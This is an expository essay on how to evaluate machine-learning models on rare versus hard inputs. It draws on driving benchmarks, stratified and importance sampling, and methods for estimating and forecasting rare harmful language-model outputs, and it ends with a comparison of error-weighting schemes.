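Garg and colleagues prove a formula for the share of a model's mistakes that come from minority groups. Each input has a label y and an attribute a that usually goes with the label without determining it, such as the background in Waterbirds. Let ρ be the share of inputs in which the two match, and call the rest the minority. The theorem assumes that the model has learned to predict the attribute instead of the label, and departs from it with a small probability ε. Then:

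share of mistakes from the minority = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues set ρ to 0.95 and ε to 0.02. Of 1,000 images, 950 have the matching background, and the model gets 2% of them wrong, or 19 images. The other 50 have the wrong background, and the model gets 98% of them wrong, or 49 images. The minority is 5% of the data but accounts for 49 of the 68 mistakes, or 72%.

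This result depends heavily on how small the minority is. The minority accounts for most of the mistakes only if ε is less than 1 − ρ, the minority's share of the data. With the same ε of 0.02, a minority of 1% would account for 33% of the mistakes and a minority of 0.1% for about 5%. The rarer a group is, the fewer mistakes the model can make elsewhere before they outnumber those from the group.

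The proof also uses the same ε for both kinds of input, so a model that gets 2% of the matching images wrong must get exactly 98% of the others wrong. Liu and colleagues' first model instead got about 13% of waterbirds on water wrong, almost no landbirds on land wrong, and most landbirds on water right. The minority made up 46% of its mistakes, well short of 72%.

Garg and colleagues' own first model also departs from the assumption. It correctly classified 18.6% of its worst group on Waterbirds, whereas an ε of 0.02 implies 2%. If ε were 0.186 for every group, the formula would put the minority share of mistakes at 19% instead of 72%. The true share may be higher, since the model could have made fewer mistakes on the matching images. The theorem explains well why minority examples can be overrepresented among mistakes, but a tester can't rely on the 72% without measuring the errors in each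 group.

A rare group can also be easy, and then the assumption fails altogether. In one such test by Garg and colleagues, a model decides whether a handwritten digit is from 0 to 4 or from 5 to 9. The training data contain only 234 images of the digit 8, about 0.5% of the total. Standard training still gave 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, and the researchers' first model classified many of the 8s correctly, so any collection of its mistakes would omit those 8s.

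The system that Garg and colleagues built on this theorem sorts images into "easy" and "hard" branches. On Waterbirds, it sent 82.2% of landbirds on water to the hard landbird branch and kept 92.3% of landbirds on land in the easy one. Landbirds on land are 19 times as numerous as landbirds on water in the training data. At those proportions, the hard branch would receive about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 landbirds on land, the remaining 7.7%. A branch can therefore collect most of a rare group and still consist mostly of common images.

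### Tests made only of rare inputs

The opposite mistake is to select inputs by rarity and assume that the test will also cover the hard ones. In the company's example, A has an error of 13.6% and B 33.6% on a test of only rare questions. On a test of only hard questions, A has an error of 43.3% and B 26.7%. The company would choose A based on the first test and B based on the second.

The rare test contains none of the common, hard questions on which A makes most of its mistakes. It also averages A's results on rare, hard questions with its results on rare, easy ones. A gets 60% of the hard ones wrong but only 2% of the easy ones, which make up four-fifths of the test. Someone who saw only the average error rate of 13.6% might think that A handles rare subjects fairly well throughout.

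Both problems would be serious for the street navigation model that Xia and colleagues tested. A test of rare episodes would leave out about three-quarters of the hard ones, and most of the episodes it included would not be hard for the model.

Test designers often select for both difficulty and rarity. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a driving test at Waymo from scenes that they say occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. They searched driving logs with a set of rules and then had people review the results. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the rules kept about 0.1% of the distance, and the reviewers kept about 30% of that.

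The 0.03% is the share of driving that passed these filters, so it doesn't give the frequency of any particular kind of scene. Many of the rules select for danger or complexity, such as a cyclist losing control or a car cutting across the lane, and others select for unusual objects. A steamroller moving slowly along an empty street might not qualify under most of these rules, however rare it is.

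To compare their dataset with others, Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro give each scene a "rarity score" from 0 to 100. The prompt defined the levels of rarity by complexity, risk and long-tail factors. A scene could score highly because it was dangerous, so a high average score is weak evidence that a dataset's scenes are infrequent.

One of the paper's experiments shows what a single score leaves out. The researchers improved a simple driving model in three steps. The score, out of 10, measures how well the planned path agrees with paths that people rated.

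| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.14 |
| With training on the new long-tail scenes | 7.22 |
| With several cameras as well | 7.30 |
| With several sampled answers as well | 7.39 |

Each step added 0.08 or 0.09 points, but the steps address different weaknesses. The extra scenes give the model more examples of unusual events. More cameras supply information that was missing from the input. Sampling several answers is meant to help with ambiguous situations. An average over all the scenes doesn't show whether these steps improved results on the same scenes or different ones. The dataset assigns every clip to one of 11 categories, such as construction or cyclists, so the results could be broken down by category. That still wouldn't separate rare scenes from hard ones, because each category can contain both.

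### Scores that combine rarity and difficulty

Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) deliberately combine the two properties in *Mining the Minoria*. They search for groups that make up a small part of the dataset and on which the model's expected loss exceeds the average by at least a chosen amount. To find them, they look for combinations of features along which the data are very skewed, then check the model's errors at the end with few examples. In Chicago crime records, this method identified the city's North Side as under-represented and poorly predicted.

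The method is useful for finding groups that a dataset serves badly because it contains too little about them. It excludes common groups by design, however often the model fails on them. For the company's two models, it would probably find the gap in B's knowledge of rare subjects but miss A's 40% error rate on common, hard questions. A fixed test of questions that are both rare and hard for the panel would be even less useful for choosing between the models, since both get 60% of them wrong.

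Lian and colleagues also combine the two properties in their tail score, which is the square root of the product of difficulty and rarity. Difficulty is a trained model's average error on a road user's path. Rarity is high if the path ends where few others do, which the researchers measure by describing the usual endpoints with a mixture of six bell-shaped distributions. They scale the rarity scores from 0 to 1, so a path with the most typical endpoint has a tail score of zero even if the model's prediction is far off. The square root makes the tail scores less spread out but keeps their order, so it doesn't affect which paths rank in the top 5%.

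Lian and colleagues use the tail score in training to give some paths more weight than others, and in testing to select the 5% and 10% of paths on which they report long-tail results. The table gives the average error in metres at the end of the path, for the best of six guesses. QCNet is an existing prediction model, and CDKFormer is the one they propose.

| Model | All paths | Top 5% by tail score |
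|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.41 | 3.55 |
| QCNet, sampling high-scoring paths more often | 1.45 | 3.48 |
| QCNet, giving high-scoring paths more weight | 1.44 | 3.50 |
| CDKFormer | 1.42 | 2.92 |

A score that combines rarity and difficulty makes sense for choosing training cases. It is reasonable to train more on a path that is both unfamiliar and badly predicted, and an engineer can try this without knowing exactly why the model fails. If the choice was poor, the engineer will see it in the errors on separate test data. Encouragingly, Wei and colleagues' image classifiers were more accurate when class size and difficulty were given equal weight than when either was used alone.

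The gains from using Lian and colleagues' score in this way were small. Sampling by tail score lowered QCNet's error on the top 5% by 2% but raised its error on all paths by almost 3%. CDKFormer has a component trained with extra weight on high-scoring paths. Removing it raised the error on the top 5% only from 2.92 to 2.94 metres, so most of CDKFormer's advantage must come from other parts of its design. A faulty recording can also look both unusual and badly predicted, so any score that multiplies rarity by prediction error may rank bad data highest.

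Mixing rare and hard inputs makes a test's score less useful for diagnosis. CDKFormer's error on the top 5% is about 18% lower than QCNet's. That could mean it is better at predicting paths to unusual places, paths that are hard for some other reason, or both. Lian and colleagues found that 73% of the highest-scoring 10% of paths went straight ahead, compared with 88% of the lowest-scoring 10%. Going straight is the most common manoeuvre, so most of the high-scoring paths must score high for some reason other than an unusual manoeuvre. The reason may be speed. A fast car ends up farther away, and a prediction of its position can miss by more metres, so speed could raise both the rarity and the difficulty of a path with an ordinary shape.

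*SAIL* (2026) characterises the long tail by the size of each path's prediction error, the risk of a collision and how erratic the movement is. Collision risk is a useful addition, because a small error matters more when another car is close. But none of the three directly measures how often a situation occurs. *SAIL* treats a large prediction error as a sign that a path departs from common patterns, so it would wrongly count a pedestrian who pauses at a busy kerb and then steps out as unusual.

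Lian and colleagues scored every path for rarity and for difficulty, then multiplied the two scores. If they had also reported the errors on the rarest 5% and on the hardest 5%, readers could have seen whether CDKFormer improved on rare paths, hard paths or both.

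## How should an evaluation sample, score and report each kind?

To keep rare and hard inputs apart, an evaluator should decide how to identify each kind before looking at the tested model's results. Otherwise the model's mistakes can influence which inputs count as rare, and its bad luck can influence which ones count as hard. Suppose a postal service wants to test a program that reads the addresses on parcels. It could proceed in this order:

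1. State the distribution and the unit of rarity. The service might count how often each address format appears in the program's training images and set a cut-off below which a format is rare.
2. Score rarity without using any model's task errors. A count of formats meets this condition, but a list of formats that the program often misreads doesn't.
3. Define hard items by a reference panel or by held-out runs. The service could give the addresses to ten other programs and call an address hard if most of them misread it. If it has no other programs, it can choose hard addresses from some of its own program's runs and score the program on different runs.
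4. Audit the answer key.
5. Freeze the item list, and record the cut-off and the panel with it.
6. Report the error in all four cells, with the number of items and an interval for each.

The audit matters most for hard items. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 200 of 10,000 addresses and the service classes 500 addresses as hard. A program that reads one of those 200 correctly is marked wrong, so nearly all 200 could end up in the hard set and make up nearly 40% of it. The auditors should check a random sample of passes as well as the failures, because correcting only the failures can never lower the score.

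Some tasks have a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on a model. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test how a car responds when another car cuts in, and grade each case by how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a crash. They leave out cases that need almost no reaction and cases in which a crash is unavoidable. Excluding unavoidable crashes removes one kind of irreducible error before the test begins.

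The postal service's report might look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of address | Share of parcels | Tested | Misread | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and easy | 90% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Common and hard | 6% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 16.7% to 23.7% |
| Rare and easy | 3.9% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| Rare and hard | 0.1% | 500 | 200 | 40% | 35.8% to 44.4% |

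These intervals assume that the items are independent. If one sender wrote 100 of the addresses, they provide less information than 100 addresses from different senders would, so the true interval is wider. Video has the same problem, because neighbouring clips show nearly the same scene. Xia and colleagues therefore grouped consecutive episodes into blocks before dividing their data, so that overlapping clips would not end up in both the training and test sets.

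### Sampling rare inputs

A random sample of 2,000 parcels would contain about two rare, hard addresses. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the inputs into strata and drawing a separate sample from each. The overall error is then a weighted sum:

estimated error in use = Σ w_k · e_k

Here e_k is the error in stratum k, and w_k is that stratum's share of the deployment distribution. For the postal service, the formula gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.06 × 20% + 0.039 × 2% + 0.001 × 40%, or about 2.2%. Dividing the 315 misread addresses by the 2,000 tested would give 15.75%, about seven times too high. If the mix of parcels changes, the service can put new weights into the same formula without repeating the test.

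The weights must be estimated from data. To estimate the share of parcels with rare, hard addresses, the service would have to classify a random sample of its parcels. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 10 such parcels, so the standard error would be roughly a third of the true share.

If a model passes every test in a stratum, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A model with failure rate p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 300 tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in those 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

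If the stratum makes up 0.1% of traffic, an evaluator needs about 300,000 random inputs to collect those 300 tests. Searching for them takes less work, but it may return an unrepresentative part of the stratum. For instance, a keyword search for rural addresses would miss those with a misspelled keyword, which may be the ones the program misreads.

The best way to divide a fixed number of tests depends on which figure needs to be precise. To make the overall average as precise as possible, the number of tests in each stratum should follow this rule:

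n_k ∝ w_k · √(e_k(1 − e_k))

This puts most of the tests into large strata and strata with error rates near 50%. The evaluator doesn't know e_k at first and has to estimate it from a small pilot. The table compares three ways to divide 2,000 parcels among the strata, in the same order as before.

| Method | Tests per stratum | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rare and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
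| Random sampling | About 1,800, 120, 78 and 2 | 0.33 points | 35 points |
| Best for the average | 1,499, 402, 91 and 8 | 0.27 points | 17 points |
| Equal numbers | 500 each | 0.42 points | 2.2 points |

The second method gives the best estimate of how many parcels will go astray, but almost no information about rare, hard addresses. Sampling equal numbers from each stratum makes the average somewhat less precise and the result for rare, hard addresses much more precise. An evaluator who wants to know about rare inputs should usually choose equal numbers.

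Liu, Wang and colleagues propose two separate tests for driverless cars for a similar reason. The first estimates the crash rate in ordinary traffic. The second checks basic skills, such as responding to a cut-in, and spreads its cases across low, medium and high risk regardless of how often each occurs. A car that passes every case in the second test receives a certificate with a stated confidence level. That confidence level depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, which may not hold if a neural network drives the car.

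They also warn against testing only unusual situations. According to a study they cite, over 90% of crashes involving driverless cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test made only of unusual scenes would therefore leave out the conditions in which most crashes happen. Unusual conditions could still be riskier per mile. If 99% of driving were ordinary, the other 1% would be about 11 times as dangerous.

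### Failures too rare to sample

Stratified sampling isn't enough when failures are extremely rare even within a stratum. To measure a failure rate to within 30% of its value, with 90% confidence, an evaluator needs about 30 failures. If a car crashes once in a million journeys, observing 30 crashes takes about 30 million journeys. As *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out, the number of tests needed for a given relative precision grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

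Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent in a simulation and then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the natural probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, the estimate from n runs is:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ [P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · failureᵢ

Here failureᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lorry swerves into the car's lane on one real journey in 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen on half of simulated journeys. A crash after such a swerve then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 simulated journeys end in such a crash and there are no other crashes, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000 journeys.

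In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) applied this method to simulated motorway traffic. They took the natural probability of each manoeuvre from recordings of real drivers. Every second, their program multiplied that probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash with the tested car. The result was high only for manoeuvres that were both reasonably likely and dangerous. The program then made these manoeuvres more frequent for the most threatening vehicle, while the others drove naturally. It altered fewer than 2% of nearby vehicles' manoeuvres.

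They tested two driving programs in runs of 400 metres. The first would have needed 43.9 million runs in natural traffic but 87,400 in the altered traffic, about 500 times fewer. The second would have needed 141 million runs in natural traffic but 23,200 in the altered traffic, about 6,000 times fewer. The correction was essential because 4.6% of the second program's altered runs ended in an accident, compared with about one in 6 million in natural traffic.

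These savings are rough estimates. When Feng and colleagues repeated the tests ten times at each of several settings, the average saving ranged from 240 to 390 times for the first program and from 15,000 to 62,000 times for the second. The variation may be partly because each test stopped once it appeared precise enough, which can happen early by luck.

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when a failure requires many unusual events in a row. In one of Feng and colleagues' settings, the altered vehicle still makes a natural choice at least half the time, so each choice can multiply a run's weight by at most 2. Twenty choices can multiply it by about a million, and then one or two runs may determine the whole estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* describes this kind of severe inefficiency in complex driving scenes.

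The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Liu, Wang and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, then adjust how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crash types resembles real statistics. If their traffic model leaves out an important cause of crashes, running more simulations won't reveal it.

Researchers have adapted these methods to language models, which may give a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts at the same prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model and reweights the answers. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly would include no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

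Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem, from the model's internal activity, more likely to turn harmful.

In both cases, the output is rare but the prompt may be common. An evaluator should therefore record these failures separately from failures on rare inputs, which more examples of an unusual prompt might fix.

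### Forecasting from the upper tail

Another approach is to extrapolate from inputs on which a model almost fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a given unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 100,000 will look safe in a normal test, but it still contains information about the risk. The researchers measure this probability for a few hundred queries and use the results to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

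They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the top 1/n of queries, statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the cut-off score ψ(n) should rise roughly in a straight line with log n:

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose the cut-off probability is 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the method predicts that it will shrink by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. One query in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%, compared with around 0.01% for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

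Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model generated 100,000 requests for each substance. In most tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a program can calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

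The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. This matters because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, those outside a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was lower, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term.

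Many small risks can also add up. If each query i has a probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

With 500,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this is over 99%, even though no single query is especially dangerous.

Extrapolation assumes that future queries will resemble those in the test. This fails if attackers change tactics after seeing how the model responds, or if customers find a new use for it. The largest forecasts in the study covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but companies may need to forecast for billions of queries. Importance sampling is better when the evaluator can describe how dangerous situations arise and how often, while extrapolation is better when there is a good sample of real queries but no such description.

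### Keeping a hard test useful

An evaluator should keep the list of hard items fixed while comparing models. If each version of a model were scored on its own worst 5% of inputs, there would still be a worst 5% however much the model improved, and the test would differ between versions. Xia and colleagues avoided this by scoring all their retrained models on the same episodes.

But a fixed list becomes less useful over time. Models improve, as the rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam shows, and Badhe and colleagues note that published test questions increasingly turn up in the training data of larger models. An evaluator can keep the old list and regularly add a list of fresh items, chosen in the same way with the same panel. Running some old models on both will show whether the lists are equally hard. If the old models score 30% on each, but a new model scores 60% on the old list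 and 45% on the fresh one, the new model may have seen some of the old questions in training.

Repeated runs are useful for finding out which items are hard, but new items usually do more for the precision of a group's average. For n items with k runs each, the standard error is:

√(B/n + W/(nk))

B is the variance in failure rate between items, and W is the average variance between runs of the same item. Suppose the average failure rate is 50%, with B = 0.09 and W = 0.16. One run on each of 1,000 items estimates that rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Ten runs on each of 100 items produce the same number of answers, but the standard error is 3.3 points. Repeated runs are still worthwhile if the stratum is so rare that no more items are available, or if users need the same correct answer every time.

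Rewording a prompt is often more informative than repeating it exactly, because scores depend heavily on phrasing. Badhe and colleagues report that this variation is greatest for rare knowledge.

Matched pairs are the best way to measure the effect of rarity itself. The two inputs in each pair should differ only in rarity, like the common-word and rare-word versions of grammar tests that White and Arase created. Suppose a model fails only the rare version in 30 of 500 pairs, only the common version in 10, and both versions in 60. Its error rate is 18% on rare versions and 14% on common ones. The standard error of this 4-point difference is about 1.3 points, because pairs with the same result on both versions cancel out. With two unrelated sets of 500 items and the same error rates, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

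### Is a filtered test fair?

Adversarial filtering removes the items that are easy for a particular model. It can make an old test hard again with little effort, but Godbole and Jia list several problems. They cite a 2021 finding by Phang and others that it can disproportionately penalise the model used for filtering. They also cite researchers who warn that the remaining items may test only the few skills that this model lacks.

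Filtering can also increase the share of ambiguous or mislabelled examples in a test set. On SNLI, human accuracy was 88% on the standard test set and 78% on the hardest adversarially filtered one. Godbole and Jia made test sets by selecting unlikely sentences, and human accuracy on these was at most about 5 points lower than on random ones. This suggests that selecting by likelihood added fewer bad examples than selecting by a model's failures.

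Their method also seems fairer to the model used for selection, because the likelihood score doesn't depend on whether that model can do the task. On Spider, GPT-2 made the selection. The gap between GPT-2 and T5-base hardly changed on the main test set, but it was 11.4 points instead of 9.3 on the version that controls for length. On three other difficult versions, which no language model had selected, the gap ranged from 8.7 to 10.1 points. The method may therefore penalize GPT-2 slightly.

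A filter can also favour the model used to apply it. Algayres and colleagues kept only test items that Llama 3.1 405B could solve, to make sure the items were answerable. This is reasonable for the much smaller models they tested, but the same test would inflate Llama's score. An evaluator can deal with both biases by excluding the filtering model and its close relatives from the ranking, or by filtering with a panel large enough that no single model has much influence.

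### How existing benchmarks choose their cases

The word "long-tail" in a benchmark's name doesn't show how its designers chose the cases. The table compares several benchmarks that use the term or have a similar purpose. Xia and colleagues built the WILD-LongTail benchmark from their rare and hard street scenes.

| Benchmark | What decided selection | Frequency or difficulty? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood Splits | Likelihood under GPT-2 | Frequency, estimated by a model |
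| LongTail-Swap | Word counts in the training text, then a check that a larger model can solve the item | Frequency |
| FreqBLiMP | Word frequency in general English | Frequency |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Failures of the models of the day | Difficulty |
| RAIR | Types of search, some of them infrequent, then one model's failures | Both, in one pool |
| WILD-LongTail | Feature counts for rare scenes, one model's errors for hard scenes | Both, scored separately |
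| WOD-E2E | Rules about situations, then human review | Both, by judgement |

WILD-LongTail comes closest to the procedure above, because it scores each property separately and records where the two overlap. Its main weakness is that it defines the hard set by a single model's errors, which puts that model at a disadvantage in any comparison.

The title of WOD-E2E, Waymo's driving benchmark, describes its scenarios as both "challenging" and "long-tail". Its rules select unusual objects and dangerous events, but also demanding situations that aren't necessarily rare, such as merging on a freeway. One category consists of "manually selected challenging scenarios".

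Xu and colleagues do not describe counting how often each type of scene occurs or checking which scenes a driving model fails. Their selection therefore relied on judgements of frequency and difficulty, not measurements. Someone could make the benchmark a test of each property by counting similar scenes in the original driving logs and running several driving models on every segment.

WOD-E2E offers a useful template for scoring hard inputs with several acceptable answers. It has human experts rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, instead of treating the driver's own path as the only right one. A model whose path stays close enough to one of the three receives that path's rating, and the score falls quickly beyond that distance.

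This choice affects which models look best. Among 19 entries to the benchmark's public ranking, the score correlated only mildly with the average distance from the driver's path. But the score can't fall below 4, so a harmless departure from the rated paths can get the same score as one that would cause a crash. Evaluators who care about dangerous departures should count them separately.

Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select driving cases that represent real traffic and also cover high-risk situations. An evaluator using such a mixture should report results for each purpose separately, because an unweighted failure rate would depend on how many high-risk cases the designers included.

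### Whose errors should count most?

Even when the error rate for each cell is known, people can disagree about how to combine the rates. For the postal service, four common methods give very different results.

| Weighting | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| By use | 2.2% error | How many staff the service needs to correct misread addresses |
| Equal weight for each cell | 15.75% error | Which program to develop when the future mix is unknown |
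| By worst group | 60% accuracy | Whether any group of customers would receive unacceptable service |
| By harm | Damage equal to 6.2 ordinary delays per 100 parcels | Whether to use the program, and where people should check its work |

Weighting inputs by use estimates how often the model will fail in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that an unbiased estimate of the overall crash rate is needed to justify the benefits of driverless cars to society. This argument is strong when all failures are about equally serious and the mix of inputs is stable. But the average can hide a very high error rate in a small group, as with the flat-topped 3s.

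Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups tested. Its supporters think good service for the majority shouldn't compensate for bad service to a minority. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a medical imaging model with high overall accuracy that consistently misses a rare but aggressive type of cancer. If the mix of groups changes, overall accuracy still can't fall below worst-group accuracy, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest part. However, this holds only for the groups in the test, and only if the accuracy within each group stays the same.

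Testing only a few items per group makes the worst group's score too low. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on each of 20 groups, and the evaluator tests 50 items from each. By chance, the worst group will typically score around 82%. The evaluator can correct this by using half of each group's items to identify the worst group and the other half to score it.

Equal weighting helps compare how well models learn at different levels of rarity. Algayres and colleagues average accuracy equally across ranges of word frequency, so words a model saw once count as much as words it saw more than 512 times. But the weights depend on how the designer divides the data, since splitting one group in two doubles its influence.

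Weighting by harm multiplies each cell's share and error by the cost of a mistake:

expected harm = Σ w_k · e_k · c_k

Suppose most rare, hard addresses are on blood samples from remote clinics, and losing a sample is 100 times as bad as delaying an ordinary parcel. These addresses are only 0.1% of the total and cause less than 2% of all misreadings, but they account for about 65% of the expected harm, so the service should probably have a person read them. People may disagree about how much worse it is to lose a sample, though, and changing 100 to 10 would reduce the addresses' share of the harm to about 16%.

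Harm is usually the best basis for deciding whether to release a model, because it accounts for both how often failures happen and how serious they are. Worst-group accuracy is a useful additional limit when the people affected can't choose another service. The evaluator should fix the weights before seeing the results, so that nobody can choose weights that favour a preferred model. The evaluator should also publish the separate error rates, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.
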